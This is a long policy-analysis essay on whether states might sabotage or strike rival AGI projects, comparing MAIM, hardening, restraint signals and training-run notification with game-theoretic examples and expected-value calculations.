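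The attack might instead make Americans angrier and less willing to compromise, as Japan's did in 1941. If the United States backed down after only 40 percent of attacks, the total would fall to 17 percent and the chance of an attack followed by refusal would rise to 25 percent. The risk of a dangerous confrontation almost doubles between the two cases, while the total changes less.

Whether a rival attacks also depends on what the United States expects. If it expected to face attacks and then give way, it might decide not to race openly, and the threat would have worked without an attack.

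The figure for the second premise looks high. The premise requires a six-month delay, but in the strike model discussed earlier, destroying existing data centers once, without touching the chip supply, would cause very little delay. China would probably have to keep attacking or use more destructive methods, and either would raise the risk of escalation that Delaney gives as a reason for restraint.

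### Long windows and short ones

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether slow or fast progress toward AGI is more dangerous. Kreps, who also co-wrote the study of attacks on nuclear programs, thinks the worst period is the uncertain one before AGI arrives. AI has no equivalent of a missile count, because much of the progress is in data, private code and computing clusters, where outsiders have trouble measuring it. Governments therefore tend to assume the worst about their rivals, and striking early can seem rational. Kreps compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

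Kreps concludes that fast progress would be safer than slow progress, provided governments could follow it. Once it arrived, AGI might also reduce the danger by helping leaders forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

Brundage considers speed itself a danger. He says Cold War stability took years of diplomacy, military contacts and new strategic ideas, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government might start a war because it thought, rightly or wrongly, that a point of no return was very close. Brundage calls such a conflict preemptive, though it would be preventive. Companies and states in a hurry also take less care over safety and security.

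Shortening the window gives governments fewer years in which to make a fatal mistake, but it may make a mistake more likely in each year. For example, a 15-year window with a 1 percent risk of attack each year would carry a total risk of 14 percent. If faster progress closed the window in two years, the total would be lower only if the annual risk stayed below about 7 percent. At 5 percent a year the total would be 10 percent, and at 10 percent a year it would be 19 percent.

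There is no good evidence on how much haste raises the annual risk, but other parts of the theory favor Brundage. A slower shift leaves more time to compensate the rival and to learn whether its fears are justified. Deadlines made Japan's decision worse in 1941. A long period of uncertainty also gives no government a reason to hurry until one decides that its opportunity is about to end.

Kreps's argument depends heavily on transparency, because it assumes that governments can see things like published test results and how much computing a developer uses. The collection's editors question whether competitors would be that open. Fast progress that rivals discovered only months later would combine the dangers that worry both authors.

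The long window may no longer be available. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete is now doubling every few months, which fits Brundage's timetable much better.

### Covert and limited attacks

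A government that would never bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centers might still sabotage them. Delaney ranks the options by severity, from unclaimed cyberattacks and sabotage to open missile strikes and then nuclear weapons, and expects China to be much less willing to use the more severe ones. States already carry out cyberattacks on one another, but no nuclear power has bombed another's AI project.

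A quiet attack probably achieves less than an open strike. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's program. Suppose that sabotage has a 0.3 chance of causing a short delay, worth 20 to the attacker, and a downside of 3 if nothing goes wrong. Against a project that is certainly dangerous, its expected value is 0.3 × 20 − 3 = 3. An open strike with a 0.8 chance of a long delay, worth 100, has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 80 = 0 if the harm from retaliation is 80.

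Now suppose the sabotage has a small chance of leading to the same open conflict, with a loss of 80. The sabotage becomes a bad choice if that chance exceeds only about 4 percent. The losses from a secret attack look small mainly because planners expect to avoid discovery or a strong response, and they could easily misjudge their odds of doing so by a few percentage points.

The victim may not know who attacked, which makes retaliation harder to threaten. The victim may also blame a rival for an accident. Rendall and colleagues describe a different danger, in which a state enters a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack has already damaged its systems, and so overestimates its strength.

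Sabotage can reduce the pressure to act before a window closes, because it lets a government slow a project quietly instead of choosing between bombing it and doing nothing. Delaney suggests that small attacks could also show how seriously China took the matter and leave time to negotiate. But each attack would give the victim a reason to improve its security. If the attacker expected to lose its access, it would face another closing window, and with less at risk, it would have less reason to hold back.

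### What CNAS recommends, and what Stokes said

Analysts have started asking governments to plan for such decisions. *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists and considers how it would affect competition between the United States and China. One of its nine recommendations is a simulation exercise in which officials would explore what might justify American action against a Chinese AGI project and what form that action could take. It also recommends tracking how close frontier systems are to important thresholds, opening diplomatic channels, and preparing to copy or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

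Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration who wrote the report, discusses military strikes as an option with grave risks. The French technology site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, cites the warning that strikes would be the most dangerous choice and the one most likely to lead to war. Stokes considers sabotage less risky. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

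Stokes's remarks at an online event on 3 September attracted more attention. *陸恐先實現「通用人工智慧」 前白宮官員：美應考慮軍事打擊或技術竊取* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 三立新聞網, reports that Stokes urged the United States to start preparing for extreme measures, including espionage and strikes on Chinese data centers. Stokes said bodies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. This is a call for planning that leaves open whether a strike would ever be wise.

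The intelligence question is a sensible place to start because it may have no satisfactory answer, given how little outsiders can learn about a training run. An exercise might conclude that the United States would never have enough evidence to justify a strike, which would be useful to know before a crisis.

Planning strikes publicly also carries risks. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), called a US think tank's proposal to attack Chinese data centers extremely reckless and said it would turn a hypothetical technology into a reason to attack civilian infrastructure. Chinese officials who read such proposals might decide to bury or disperse their data centers. American planners could then see a closing window for a strike, partly because of their own public discussion.

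CNAS divides the path to AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is on the verge of it, only one has it, and both have it. An attack to prevent a monopoly would come in the second phase, and an attack to keep one in the third. CNAS warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, so leaders might not know which decision they were facing.

CNAS also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. Its owner would have to find valuable uses that cost less than the alternatives, and would sometimes fail. A government that accepted this argument would have less reason to treat the first appearance of AGI as its last chance to act.

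### What advisers do in exercises

RAND has tested how people might advise an American president in these situations. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the Two Moonshots exercise. Participants first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked the government for help. Participants discussed each development with a simulated national security adviser and recommended a response.

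Participants often recommended helping American companies go faster by investing capital, relaxing energy rules or giving them access to sensitive government data. Those who expected whoever reached AGI first to gain a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. They also considered more seriously measures that might help American AI but weaken stability between the two countries.

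Other participants worried more about losing control of AI than about falling behind China, and were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Participants thus gave opposite advice based on the same reports, which supports Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on beliefs.

The exercise also showed a risk of haste, because the advisers most convinced that time was short wanted to skip the procedures that might have revealed a mistake. Participants as a group wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI gave its owner a durable advantage, but no government has a proven way to do that.

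The exercise is limited evidence about a real crisis because it consisted of only six discussions, and the participants knew that nobody would die. It also asked only for American responses, whereas the MAIM argument is usually about a Chinese attack. Girven, describing the wider series of exercises for RAND, calls it a growing body of evidence on how people reason about AGI. That evidence is better for judging which arguments persuade advisers than for estimating how often a president would order an attack.

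### What game theory adds

Formal models are more pessimistic. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models the contest between the United States and China. As RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) explains it, each country may push ahead as fast as it can because it is afraid to slow down alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where two prisoners each do better by betraying the other.

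Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that if the two countries play only once, the dominant outcome is for each to sabotage the other. A simple version with invented payoffs shows how this can happen:

| | Rival holds back | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 for you, 3 for the rival | 1 for you, 4 for the rival |
| You sabotage | 4 for you, 1 for the rival | 2 for you, 2 for the rival |

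Whatever the other does, each side raises its own payoff by 1 by sabotaging the other's project. Both therefore do so and end up with 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if neither had.

Real states deal with each other repeatedly and can punish each other later. If each threatens to answer one act of sabotage with sabotage forever, both do better by holding back as long as they value the next round at least half as much as the present one. A decisive AI project weakens this restraint because it might end the contest. Suppose a state values the next round at 0.9 of the present one but thinks there is a 50% chance that there will be no next round. It then effectively values the next round at 0.45, which is below one half, so holding back is no longer the better choice.

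The table leaves out retaliation by other means, such as sanctions or military force. If sabotage brought a further penalty of more than 1, each country would do better to hold back even in a single round. The penalty could be enormous between nuclear powers, but a state that sabotages in secret may expect to escape it. The model therefore explains covert attacks better than open ones.

Root extends the model to include dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of AI or AI spreading to terrorists. These dangers could make cooperation possible, because a country that won the race might still suffer from the AI it had built.

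### What Chinese leaders seem to think

Chinese leaders would attack American compute only if they believed a window was closing, and there is little public evidence that they believe this. CNAS finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's AI priorities, but that it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never do so. It describes China's approach as a messy mixture that is still developing. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

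Delaney adds that influential people in China appear more skeptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If that is right, China's leaders might not notice the window until it has closed. Delaney still estimates a 70 percent chance that they will come to fear American superintelligence, because Chinese intelligence on American AI is good and the effects of AI will become harder to ignore.

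The idea that the winner takes everything is easier to find in Washington. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to develop AGI, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The public argument that AGI would be decisive is therefore more prominent in the country that has the most compute and the leading models. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that a leader protecting its position is the more likely attacker, although slogans about winning are weak evidence of a willingness to start a war.

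Public statements are a poor guide to what governments privately fear. Kennedy's interest in attacking China's nuclear program, for example, stayed out of the historical record for 25 years. China's government would have good reason to hide alarm about American AI, since admitting it would reveal weakness and might encourage the United States to press its advantage. Chinese opinion could also change quickly if an American model produced an obvious military breakthrough.

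According to CNAS, the leaders of the two governments discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Such a channel could help each side understand what the other fears, but it could also reveal that one side's fears are greater than the other had assumed.

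## Proposals for getting through the dangerous period

A rival deciding whether to attack early has to weigh how far its chance of success will fall if it waits, how sure it is that the project is dangerous, what it would gain by stopping the project, and how much retaliation would hurt it. Proposals for preventing an attack are meant to change one or more of these factors, and a measure that improves one can make another worse.

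The invented numbers from the strike calculation are useful for comparing the proposals. Stopping a dangerous project is worth 100 to the rival, retaliation does it 30 units of harm, and protection cuts a strike's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.4. Even if the rival expects to learn by waiting whether the project is dangerous, it attacks early once it is more than 43 percent sure that the project is.

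### Leaving compute exposed

One proposal, MAIM, would keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage, so the window would never close. If the rival's chance of success will stay at 0.8, it loses nothing by waiting for better evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues think that states can already sabotage one another's projects easily enough to deter a bid for dominance, and that governments should work to preserve this ability.

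They consider burying compute a poor solution. An underground site would take years to build, and it could raise a project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars and divert money from chips. The owner would struggle to enlarge it if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Hackers and disloyal staff would still be a danger, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction or threaten something else the owner valued. Because even rumors of a bunker could cause alarm, they recommend formal understandings between states not to fortify data centers.

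The precedent for an agreement to keep data centers exposed is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to retaliation. A ban on bunkers would be practical in one respect, since a rival would probably notice a large bunker long before it was finished. But the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. If a state withdrew from an agreement on data centers, its rival would immediately face a closing window in which to attack them.

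Hendrycks and colleagues also want to prevent attacks on harmless projects. They suggest inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, perhaps by an AI system that would examine the code on site and report only whether the owner was keeping to agreed limits. They also propose building data centers far from cities, to spare civilians if the centers are attacked.

Keeping the buildings exposed gives a rival one less reason to hurry. But a rival with proof of danger would still gain 50 by attacking (0.8 × 100 − 30), and MAIM relies on the threat of such an attack. The rival would also still have to act before a decisive training run ended.

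Compute will not stay exposed without effort, because ordinary commercial growth steadily shortens the delay that an attack would cause. In a comment on a critical article by Wildeford and Delaney, a defender of MAIM accepts that technical change could erode it, but suggests that states might agree to centralize their compute anyway and to disclose how much they have, where it is, and what it is doing. Keeping compute exposed would then mean restricting how companies build, which is a much larger demand than asking them not to dig bunkers.

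### Whether threats of sabotage would work

Deterrence is easier when both sides can recognize the act that will bring a response. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable and the victim knows who is responsible. But a country would approach superintelligence in many small steps, they write, and perhaps none of them would seem worth a war.

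Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that there is a useful line, which a state crosses when a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. They add that a vague line can be enough. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has tried to find out. The comparison is only partly reassuring. Everyone would notice if the power grid failed, but AI already speeds up AI research considerably, and the change from helping researchers to replacing them may have no obvious date.

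In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that even a clear line is useless if rivals cannot see who has crossed it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had needed far less infrastructure than leading American models. A government that judged progress by counting chips could miss a breakthrough of that kind. It could also wrongly infer a bid for superintelligence from chips that China was buying for a national cloud service.

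Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first. This worry is less convincing than the one about speed, because destroying a rival's data centers would not stop its missiles from hitting one's own. On speed, Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt a project. But a few months might not be enough to establish that an attack was justified, even if it were enough time to carry one out.

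*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary by three RAND researchers published soon after the MAIM proposal, doubted the proposal's threat of attack. Mazarr restates their objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it. Governments would also have to watch each other for an ambiguous danger sign while standing ready to strike, which the three researchers called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

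Their commentary also pointed out that a state loses its project whether it gives in or suffers an attack. If finishing the project were worth 100 to the state and having it stopped would waste 20, the state would do better to continue unless the chance of being stopped was above about 83 percent. Sabotage would persuade a determined state to give up only if it were nearly certain to work or brought further punishment.

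Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop such a state. Threats could slow it down, steer it toward less risky methods and make it spend money on protection. They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. That is fair about espionage and bad intelligence, since governments would spy on each other's AI projects with or without a doctrine, but it is a weaker defense of announcing in advance that certain kinds of AI research will lead to an attack.

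They write that if a state hardened its project with bunkers despite warnings, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. In the calculation, a rival that was 30 percent sure would wait, but if seeing construction made it 50 percent sure, it would attack early. A government that had adopted MAIM would therefore be especially dangerous to a state that had decided to protect itself.

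### The case for protection

Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite strategy, in which the United States would harden its compute, promise massive retaliation and make its progress hard to judge. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without close coordination between the two countries. The secrecy is the most doubtful part because, although it makes an attack harder to plan, it also leaves a frightened rival without evidence that the project is harmless.

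In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts ways of averting an attack into three approaches. One of these, "protect and preempt," means making an attack unlikely to succeed through active defenses, concealment, hardening and spare capacity, including capacity in allied countries. These measures do not depend on anyone believing a promise, but the owner must pay for most of them in advance, and the attacker can target whatever remains unprotected. Protection also does little to deter an attack that costs almost nothing to try. Preempting means attacking the rival's forces before it can use them, which Mueller warns could trigger a major war.

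"Threaten and respond" means deterring attacks by threatening more severe retaliation. This may be cheaper than protection, because the United States already pays for armed forces meant to deter China. Mueller thinks a threat to hit the attacker's AI projects would be too weak, since a state that was losing the race might gladly lose its own project if the leader's were destroyed too. Threats of heavier retaliation are believable as a response to open bombardment, but much less so as a response to limited sabotage, particularly if the attacker expects to stay anonymous.

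"Reassure and reward" means making peace more attractive to the rival. Governments could let their companies exchange technology, open their projects to scrutiny, or deliberately leave compute exposed. Mueller notes that leaving compute exposed would be hard for the United States because its AI industry is large, redundant and privately owned. Rewards work best when they are ongoing and stop if the rival misbehaves.

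Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies mainly on protection. It calls for making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter the new military uses that rivals find for AI. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the AI race or slow it.

Resilience would influence China by lowering its chance of stopping an American project and shortening the delay an attack would cause. Countermeasures would influence the United States, which would gain less from attacking a Chinese project if it had less to fear from Chinese AGI. That matters if, as Burdette and Demelash believe, the likelier attacker is a leading state protecting its monopoly. But rapidly self-improving AI might produce new threats faster than armed forces could counter them.

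Once complete, this kind of protection would leave no window to exploit, just as permanent exposure would. The danger lies in getting there.

### Whether order and speed matter

Mueller's chapter offers some evidence on how to protect compute without provoking an attack. He finds that many resilience measures pose little or no threat to other countries, although they make the industry less efficient. He also recommends that experts first look for the weaknesses most likely to invite an attack, searching as an attacker would. The following points about timing are inferences from the strike calculation, not Mueller's recommendations.

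Adding protection is safest while the stakes still look low. Suppose a bunker is about to open and the rival is only 20 percent sure that the project is dangerous. Attacking is worth −14 (0.2 × 80 − 30), so the rival lets the bunker open. If the rival were 50 percent sure, it would attack.

Frontier compute grows so fast that a bunker started early would be too small by the time it opened. Early spending therefore makes most sense on things that keep their value, such as spare power supplies, fast links between sites, air defenses and plans for moving a training run to other chips. As of late 2026, governments are already discussing AGI as a military problem, so the quiet period may be ending.

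Building in small steps is safer than building all at once if the rival expects to learn something between steps. In the strike calculation, such a rival had to be much surer before rushing to stop gradual dispersal than before rushing to stop a bunker about to open. A government could lose this benefit by announcing a large program with a completion date, as the United States did with its MX missile shelters, because the rival might then react to the whole program at once. Each step also has to protect something as soon as it is finished.

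Keeping dangerous work out of partly protected sites is a more doubtful proposal. A rival would have less immediate cause for alarm if a new underground hall ran only ordinary services at first, but it would still fear how the owner would use the hall once an attack could no longer reach it. The restriction would therefore help only if inspections continued after construction was complete.

Partial protection can also remove the milder options and leave the violent ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, MAIM would rest on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable. The degree of danger depends on how much a rival would lose to retaliation. If an open strike brought a loss of 80, even a rival certain of the danger would gain nothing from it, and without the option of sabotage it might do nothing. If it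 feared the project so much that stopping it was worth 150, the strike would be worth 40.

Better security against theft also gives rivals more reason to attack a cluster, because a rival that can steal a model has less need to destroy the cluster. Weights still need guarding, since criminals and terrorists could steal them too. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to secure their weights against such groups, which would also make the developers' projects somewhat harder for states to sabotage. But the added incentive to attack may be a reason not to block both theft and physical attack within the same few months.

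### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

A third group of proposals aims to reduce the rival's fear, which the proposals for exposure and protection take for granted. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They identify two obstacles.

The power-shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may be trivial once the country is vastly more powerful. The type-shift problem is that the country's intentions may change, either because new leaders replace those who made the promise or because the same leaders want different things once they can dominate everyone else.

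Patell and Guest use a simple game to test which signals could work. The United States may be restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. The United States sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the United States gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. For example, exploiting the advantage might be worth 100 to an aggressive United States, and a preventive war might mean a loss of 30.

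A large sacrifice made in advance doesn't show the rival whether the United States is aggressive or restrained, because either type would make it. If the sacrifice lowers its payoff by 20, an aggressive United States will accept that, because it then avoids the war, exploits its advantage and ends up with 80. A restrained one will accept it too, since losing 20 is better than losing 30.

A penalty for breaking the promise works better, provided it is large enough. A penalty of 120 would deter even an aggressive United States, which would lose 20 by exploiting its advantage, but with a penalty of 60 it would still gain 40. If the advantage turns out to be worth 1,000, neither penalty would deter it, which is the power-shift problem in its simplest form. Damage to a country's reputation, the usual penalty for breaking a public promise, is probably far too small.

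One way to create a larger penalty is to give another country control of something valuable. Patell and Guest suggest keeping a significant number of American AI chips somewhere the United States has little control. American developers could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Patell and Guest see several difficulties, including that nobody knows how many chips would be enough and that a United States strong enough to dominate its rivals might take the chips back.

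Another proposal is to build AI systems that could not help with an attack on another country's survival, or would refuse to. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would have to check both that the known systems had this limit and that no secret systems lacked it. More ordinary measures include giving Congress a stronger role in decisions to use force and appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. Regular diplomacy helps a little with the type-shift problem because it keeps providing new evidence of what the current leaders want.

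Some of these signals could backfire. If the Pentagon announced stricter oversight of secret weapons derived from AI, for example, rivals might conclude that such weapons were on the way. Patell and Guest think the benefits would probably outweigh this risk.

They are more hopeful about a rival that has doubts, which is the realistic case. The rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether the United States would use it. Suppose the rival sees a 60 percent chance that the project will succeed and an 80 percent chance that the United States would then use the result against it. It then puts the overall danger at 48 percent, above the 43 percent at which it attacks early. If diplomacy and new laws cut the second figure to 70 percent, its estimate of the danger falls to 42 percent and it waits. Modest reassurance can be enough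 when a rival is close to the threshold, but it will not help much with one that is almost certain of the danger.

### Mazarr's alternative to MAIM

Under Resilient Equilibrium, a proposal by Michael Mazarr of RAND, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would watch the other's progress closely, and the United States would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important part of the proposal is making both the AI industry and society more resilient, the industry through dispersal, hardening and spare capacity, and society through better cybersecurity and disaster planning.

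The proposal depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no single moment gives one country control over the rest. The steady trend in AI capabilities so far supports this expectation, and a gradual arrival would leave time for resilience to grow. Mazarr acknowledges that leaders might act differently if they came to believe such a moment was coming. A burst of AI self-improvement could convince them that it was.

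A promise not to attack will not hold back a government that believes its survival is at stake, which is when the promise matters most. It could still help earlier, by making routine planning for such attacks harder to justify. Keeping level with a rival reduces a country's own temptation to attack, but a leader that invests heavily to stay ahead gives its rival more to fear. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* goes further in calming the American side, arguing from a strategy of restraint that a rival's lead matters only if it threatens American security.

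Mazarr also criticizes MAIM's analogy with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence kept the peace because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by going first, whereas MAIM relies on each side's ability to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference but say their argument rests on the features of AI, not on the nuclear comparison. Still, the difference explains why Mazarr wants AI projects to be able to survive an attack, while Hendrycks and colleagues want them to remain easy to stop.

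### Would notice of large training runs help?

Governments could agree to announce large training runs in advance, or to limit how fast the runs grow. Advance notice has a precedent in a 1988 agreement under which Washington and Moscow tell each other before they launch long-range missiles. Those notices are reassuring because the other side learns that a launch is only a test. But a rival given notice of a decisive training run might learn how long it had left to attack.

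The effect depends on what else the rival learns. Take a rival that is 50 percent sure a run is dangerous and has a 0.8 chance of stopping it at any time before it ends:

| What the rival knows | What it does |
|---|---|
| Neither the end date nor whether proof will come in time | Attacks at once if it sees more than a 60 percent chance that the run will finish first |
| The end date, with no prospect of better evidence | Attacks before that date, since attacking is worth 10 and letting the run finish is worth nothing |
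| The end date, with an inspection due before it | Waits, since waiting is worth 25, and attacks only if the inspection finds danger |

An owner who only gives notice is therefore telling rivals their deadline for attacking. With a trusted inspection as well, rivals don't have to act on a guess about whether the run is dangerous. The rival in the last row still attacks if the run proves dangerous, so the owner would also need a way to change or stop the run after a bad result.

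Inspections of this kind would be hard to arrange. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is poorly suited to traditional arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed. Inspectors who could tell the two apart would also see a country's commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel, with common standards that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. These standards would help rivals judge how a finished model was being used, but they would help less with a training run, because the resulting model might serve either purpose.

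A limit on growth could help more than notice would, because it would make any single run less likely to be decisive. It would have to restrict more than the size of runs, since better software and reinforcement learning can produce large gains without a larger run. If the limit expired on a fixed date, it would create a new deadline, as both sides prepared for the day they could resume. A limit that lasted until both governments agreed on a replacement would avoid this, though either could still withdraw.

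### Where the proposals conflict

Mueller writes that a state cannot maximize both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival. The proposals differ mainly in which of the two they give up.

| Proposal | What it mainly changes | Main cost or danger |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Keeps the rival's later chance of success as high as its present one | The project stays open to attack, and a training run still has a deadline |
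| Hardening with massive retaliation | Lowers the chance of success and raises the cost of attacking | The rival has reason to hurry during construction |
| AGI Rideout | Lowers the chance of success and the delay from an attack, and reduces American fear of rivals' AI | Protection takes time and may slow AI development |
| Demonstrating restraint | Lowers the rival's belief that the owner would use an advantage against it | Promises may lose their force as power grows |
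| Resilient Equilibrium | Lowers both the rival's fear and its chance of success | Protection may undermine the reassurance |

Some of these proposals conflict with each other. Chips held abroad as a guarantee of good behavior must stay within reach of the country they are meant to reassure, so their owner cannot also count them as survivable compute. Storing a checkpoint at a second site is among the cheapest forms of protection, but it weakens Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) because an attack on the first site no longer stops the training run. Openness can also undermine security, since information that shows a project is harmless can help an enemy attack or copy it.

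The danger may be greatest when two governments follow different proposals. If both accept permanent exposure, or both expect the other to protect its compute gradually, neither has much reason to be surprised. But if one country starts dispersing its compute for safety while the other has adopted MAIM, the second may treat the dispersal as a hostile act.

Changing strategies would also open a window of vulnerability. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as a way to hold off conflict for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. If that arrangement allowed hardened sites, the move would create the period of construction that MAIM had avoided, when AI was more powerful. The two sides would need to agree on the change before either began to build.

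Two measures fit almost any of these strategies because neither requires a government to decide first whether its data centers should be easy or hard to destroy. Mueller singles out the ability to identify who carried out a covert attack, which makes threats of retaliation more credible and helps a government avoid blaming a rival for an accident. The other measure is direct talks about which kinds of AI project each side fears.
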